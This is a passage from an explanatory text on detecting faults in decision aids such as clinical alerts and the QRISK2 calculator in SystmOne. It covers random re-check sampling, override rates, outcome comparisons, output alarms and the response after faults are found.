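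Time made a large difference. After 20 outputs, only about 14 per cent of people would have reported even a 10-point fall, whichever aid they had. Tan and colleagues estimate that half would have reported a fall of 16 to 18 points by then, but they extrapolated those figures, since the experiment included no fall of more than 10 points.

These conditions were easier than those in most workplaces. The participants knew that the aid might get worse, had a button for reporting it and inspected every screen themselves. The aid was also wrong at least 10 per cent of the time. By contrast, when an aid's error rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent, 100 outputs contain on average only two more errors.

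### Four faulty alerts in a Boston hospital

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid gland. The alert suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a test in the past year. In November 2009 the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs how this affected the alert.

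Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts still worked. New patients had the new code and got no alerts, but none were due until they had taken the drug for a year. The number of alerts therefore didn't change for a year, and then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 one of the researchers tried to show this alert while demonstrating the record system. It failed to appear for several test patients, and the hospital fixed it the next day.

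The researchers then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over the years. An alert that suggested lead tests for two-year-olds had dwindled and stopped in 2009, then started again in 2011. Somebody had added conditions on sex and smoking status to its rule without specifying which values should count, so the alert could never appear. Wright and colleagues suspect the person meant to edit a different rule. Somebody later removed the conditions, and nobody recorded either change in the hospital's log.

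The researchers estimated the size of each fault by comparing the actual number of alerts each day with a predicted number. They based the prediction on periods when the alert worked, allowing for long-term growth and quieter weekends.

| Alert | How long the fault lasted | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing | A demonstration |
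| Lead test for two-year-olds | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | Graphs drawn after the alert had started working again |
| All reminders, after a software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users complained at once |
| Aspirin and similar drugs for heart patients | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost at once |

These are counts of alerts, and the number of patients was probably much smaller, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained reminders for a mammogram and a cholesterol test. A doctor would notice those errors without a monitoring system, but when a reminder for a lead test is missing, nothing on the screen shows the error.

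Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 doctors in charge of hospital information systems, and 27 of them had experienced at least one such malfunction. Twenty-four said they had learned of malfunctions from user reports, while only six had found any by reviewing reports on alert performance. The sample was small and not representative, and the survey probably undercounts missing alerts because users rarely report them. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine later cases from several organisations, including alerts that failed to appear.

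### The QRISK2 fault

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. British family doctors (GPs) use it to help decide which patients to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The software company TPP had built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, its record system for GP practices. The calculator could fill in a patient's details automatically from the record.

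For some patients, it filled them in wrongly. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), some clinical codes were missing from the tool, and TPP had also made mistakes translating between two coding systems. Suppose a patient's record contains a risk-raising diagnosis under a code the calculator doesn't recognise. The calculator then treats the patient as not having the condition, and the score comes out too low.

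NHS England wrote to practices about the fault in June 2016, and *In full*, published in the GP magazine Pulse, reprints the letter. TPP had identified the errors in April 2016, but scores since 2009 might be wrong. The average gap between old and recalculated scores seemed fairly small, and part of it came from changes in patients' health. The gap mattered most where it moved a patient across a treatment threshold. National guidance at the time was to consider statins above a 10 per cent risk, and until 2014 the threshold had been 20 per cent.

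According to the letter, an average practice might have to review up to about 100 patients. Spread evenly from 2009 to early 2016, that is little more than one a month across the whole practice. The score would usually have looked plausible. A doctor could have exposed the fault by clearing the form and typing in the patient's details, but the calculator was designed to save doctors that work.

The official statements don't explain how TPP found the errors. On 29 April, GPs received lists of affected patients, but these went back only to October 2015. In May TPP disabled the calculator, and Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that the medicines regulator had directed it to. On 9 June the regulator, MHRA (2016), announced that TPP had fixed the problem. It said that scores might have been too high or too low, but that the overall risk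 to the affected patients was low. The next day TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, across 2,600 practices. That total is the company's own, although it agrees with the NHS letter's estimate of 100 patients per practice.

### Re-checking a random sample

The most direct way to find such faults is to draw a random sample of outputs every month and have somebody work out the right answer for each. The reviewer should not see the aid's advice or the operator's decision, since either could influence the answer. The reviewer also needs the original evidence, because someone who recalculated QRISK2 scores from the details that SystmOne had filled in would have repeated the mistake.

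The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a fault from bad luck. Suppose the aid is normally wrong 2 per cent of the time, and the team raises an alarm when the number of errors is more than two standard deviations above what it expects. With n outputs and a normal error rate of p, the alarm goes off above

np + 2 × √(np(1 − p))

In a sample of 100, the team expects 2 errors with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the limit is 4.8 and the alarm goes off at 5 errors. If the error rate doubles to 4 per cent, the sample will contain 4 errors on average, and the chance of 5 or more is only about 37 per cent. In a sample of 1,000, the team expects 20 errors, and the alarm goes off at 29. If the rate doubles, the sample will contain 40 errors on average, and the alarm will go off about 97 per cent of the time.

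| Outputs re-checked | Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm if errors double | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 37% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 97% | 3% |

If each re-check takes 10 minutes, 100 of them take about 17 hours and 1,000 take about 167 hours. A team that has time for only 100 a month has a 75 per cent chance of at least one alarm within three months of the change, and a 94 per cent chance within six. But even if nothing changes, it has nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so after an alarm it is sensible to draw a second, larger sample before doing anything drastic.

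Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer gets 1 per cent of cases wrong, an aid with a 2 per cent error rate will appear to be wrong about 3 per cent of the time. A third person should settle the disagreements, which are few enough to make this practical.

A general sample can also miss a fault that affects only one kind of case. If 1 per cent of recommendations concern a particular drug and half of those are wrong, the overall error rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Sampling new equipment, new sites and recently changed rules more heavily, and reporting their results separately, helps reveal such faults.

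For alerts, the sample has to include patients for whom no alert appeared. Reviewers who checked only the thyroid alerts that doctors received could have found them all correct and still missed the fault.

### What override rates can and can't show

The override rate is the share of outputs that operators reject or change. Most systems can record it automatically, so tracking it takes almost no effort. A sudden rise can reveal a fault that operators find obvious. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* links an increase in overrides to malfunctions that follow changes in software, working practice or clinical recommendations. But operators can't override an alert that never appears, so the rate is useless for finding missing alerts.

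The override rate is also a weak signal of subtle errors. In the illustration, operators override 568 of 10,000 recommendations, or 5.7 per cent. If the aid's error rate doubles and the mix of errors stays the same, the override rate rises to only about 6.4 per cent, because most overrides are of correct advice and their number hardly changes. An increase that small is detectable in 10,000 recommendations but not in 1,000.

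A fall in the override rate is harder to interpret. The aid may have improved, giving operators less to object to, or operators may be checking its advice less closely. In this invented comparison, the rate falls by the same amount in both cases.

| Per 10,000 recommendations | Before | Better aid | Weaker check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 568 | 143 | 143 |
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 100 | 200 |
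| Errors caught | 78 | 39 | 45 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 490 | 104 | 98 |
| Errors that get through | 122 | 61 | 155 |

A manager who reviewed only the overrides could not tell the last two columns apart. The overrides are justified in 27 per cent of cases with the better aid and 31 per cent with the weaker check, so the weaker check would, if anything, look slightly better.

With the better aid, about 6 in every 1,000 recommendations that operators accepted are wrong, compared with about 16 with the weaker check. A blind re-check of a large enough sample of accepted recommendations will therefore usually distinguish the two cases. Planted errors can also distinguish them, because the catch rate stays at 39 per cent with the better aid but falls to about 23 per cent with the weaker check.

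The fall in the override rate from 5.7 to 1.4 per cent must mean that operators challenge correct advice less often than before. If they still wrongly challenged 5 per cent of it, even a perfect aid would have an override rate of 5 per cent. The change could be because the drafts have become clearer, or because operators have stopped reading them. The time operators spend on each draft may help to show which.

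### Comparing advice with outcomes

Outcomes can reveal errors that no reviewer could find from the record. They have to be compared with predictions across a group, because a single outcome is weak evidence about a single prediction. Suppose a calculator gives each of 10,000 people a 10 per cent risk of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. If the scores are right and the risk is spread evenly, about 100 of them will have one in the first year. If 150 do, the scores are almost certainly too low, since chance would rarely move the number by more than 20. With 1,000 people, the same fault would produce about 15 cases instead of 10, which could easily be chance. A single practice would therefore struggle to find the fault, but a software supplier or a health service with data from thousands of practices could detect it within a year.

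The advice itself can distort the comparison. People with high scores are more likely to take statins, which prevent some heart attacks, so correct scores can look too high. The NHS letter described a version of this problem in some patients on statins whose old score was above 10 per cent and whose recalculated score was below it. The drug had lowered their cholesterol, so nobody could say what their correct score would have been without treatment. The letter advised GPs to explain this and let patients choose whether to continue taking statins.

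Other aids prevent anyone from seeing the outcome. A lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. It would have to approve a small random share of them to find out, and that costs money.

### Alarms on the aid's output

An alarm on the aid's output can work without the right answers because it compares what the aid produces now with what it normally produces, such as the number of alerts per day or the share of patients above a treatment threshold. Wright and colleagues predicted daily alert counts to measure past faults, but the same predictions could be run every night. The lead alert was missing about 208 times a day, so a daily comparison would have shown almost immediately that it had stopped firing entirely.

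The thyroid alert would have been harder to detect as faulty. Over the whole period it appeared 29 per cent less often than expected, but the decline was so gradual that each month looked much like the one before. Comparing each month with the same month a year or two earlier would have been more likely to reveal the fault. Dividing the number of alerts by the number of patients on amiodarone would be better still, because that ratio should stay fairly steady while the alert works.

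This kind of alarm also works only if the aid was right to begin with. Some of the QRISK2 errors dated from 2009, so an alarm installed in 2012 would have treated the faulty scores as normal. And because some scores were too high and others too low, the average might not have looked odd. TPP could have run a better test by entering the details of a few hundred patients with varied histories by hand into the online QRISK2 calculator, which didn't have the fault, and comparing the scores.

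A fixed set of test cases with known answers is useful for the same reason. Wright and colleagues recommend testing existing rules as well as new ones after every change to the alerts and every major upgrade, and having someone other than the rule's author run the tests. A test case for a fictional two-year-old with no lead test would have exposed the fault in that alert on the day the fault began.

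Alarms can also fail, and people who depend on them may then do worse than people who never had them. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested this with 192 people in an air traffic control simulation. One tool resolved conflicts between aircraft, and some participants also had a tool that highlighted the conflicts. When the resolving tool failed once, people with working highlights noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people without highlights, and the share who missed the failure was 8 percentage points lower. When the highlights failed at the same time, the share who missed the resolving tool's failure was 15 points higher than among people who had never had highlights. A monitoring team should therefore occasionally test its alarm with a known fault.

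### After a fault is found

Somebody has to decide quickly whether to leave a faulty aid running. GP leaders told Pulse that pop-up messages in SystmOne had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP disabled the calculator. A warning like that leaves each doctor to guess which scores are wrong. If a safe alternative exists, as the online calculator did, switching off the faulty tool does little harm. Otherwise, the organisation has to weigh the tool's errors against the good advice that operators would lose.

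Operators also need someone to report faults to. At the Boston hospital, users often knew about malfunctions when the software developers and patient safety staff did not. A single inbox for reports from every department would let somebody notice that ten doctors had each seen one odd result.

Finding the people affected depends on records made long before anyone suspected a fault. The organisation needs to keep each output with its date, the data it was based on and the version of the aid that produced it. The Boston hospital automatically logged changes to its alerts, but the log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to learn what had happened to the lead alert.

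Even with good records, the repair can take longer than the search. Some of the affected QRISK2 patients had moved to practices with other record systems, and those practices needed separate notices. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 for each affected patient they reviewed, at TPP's expense. By the company's count of patients, the total could have been about £1.7 million. Practices had until 31 October 2017 to start any treatment found necessary in the reviews, 18 months after TPP found the errors.
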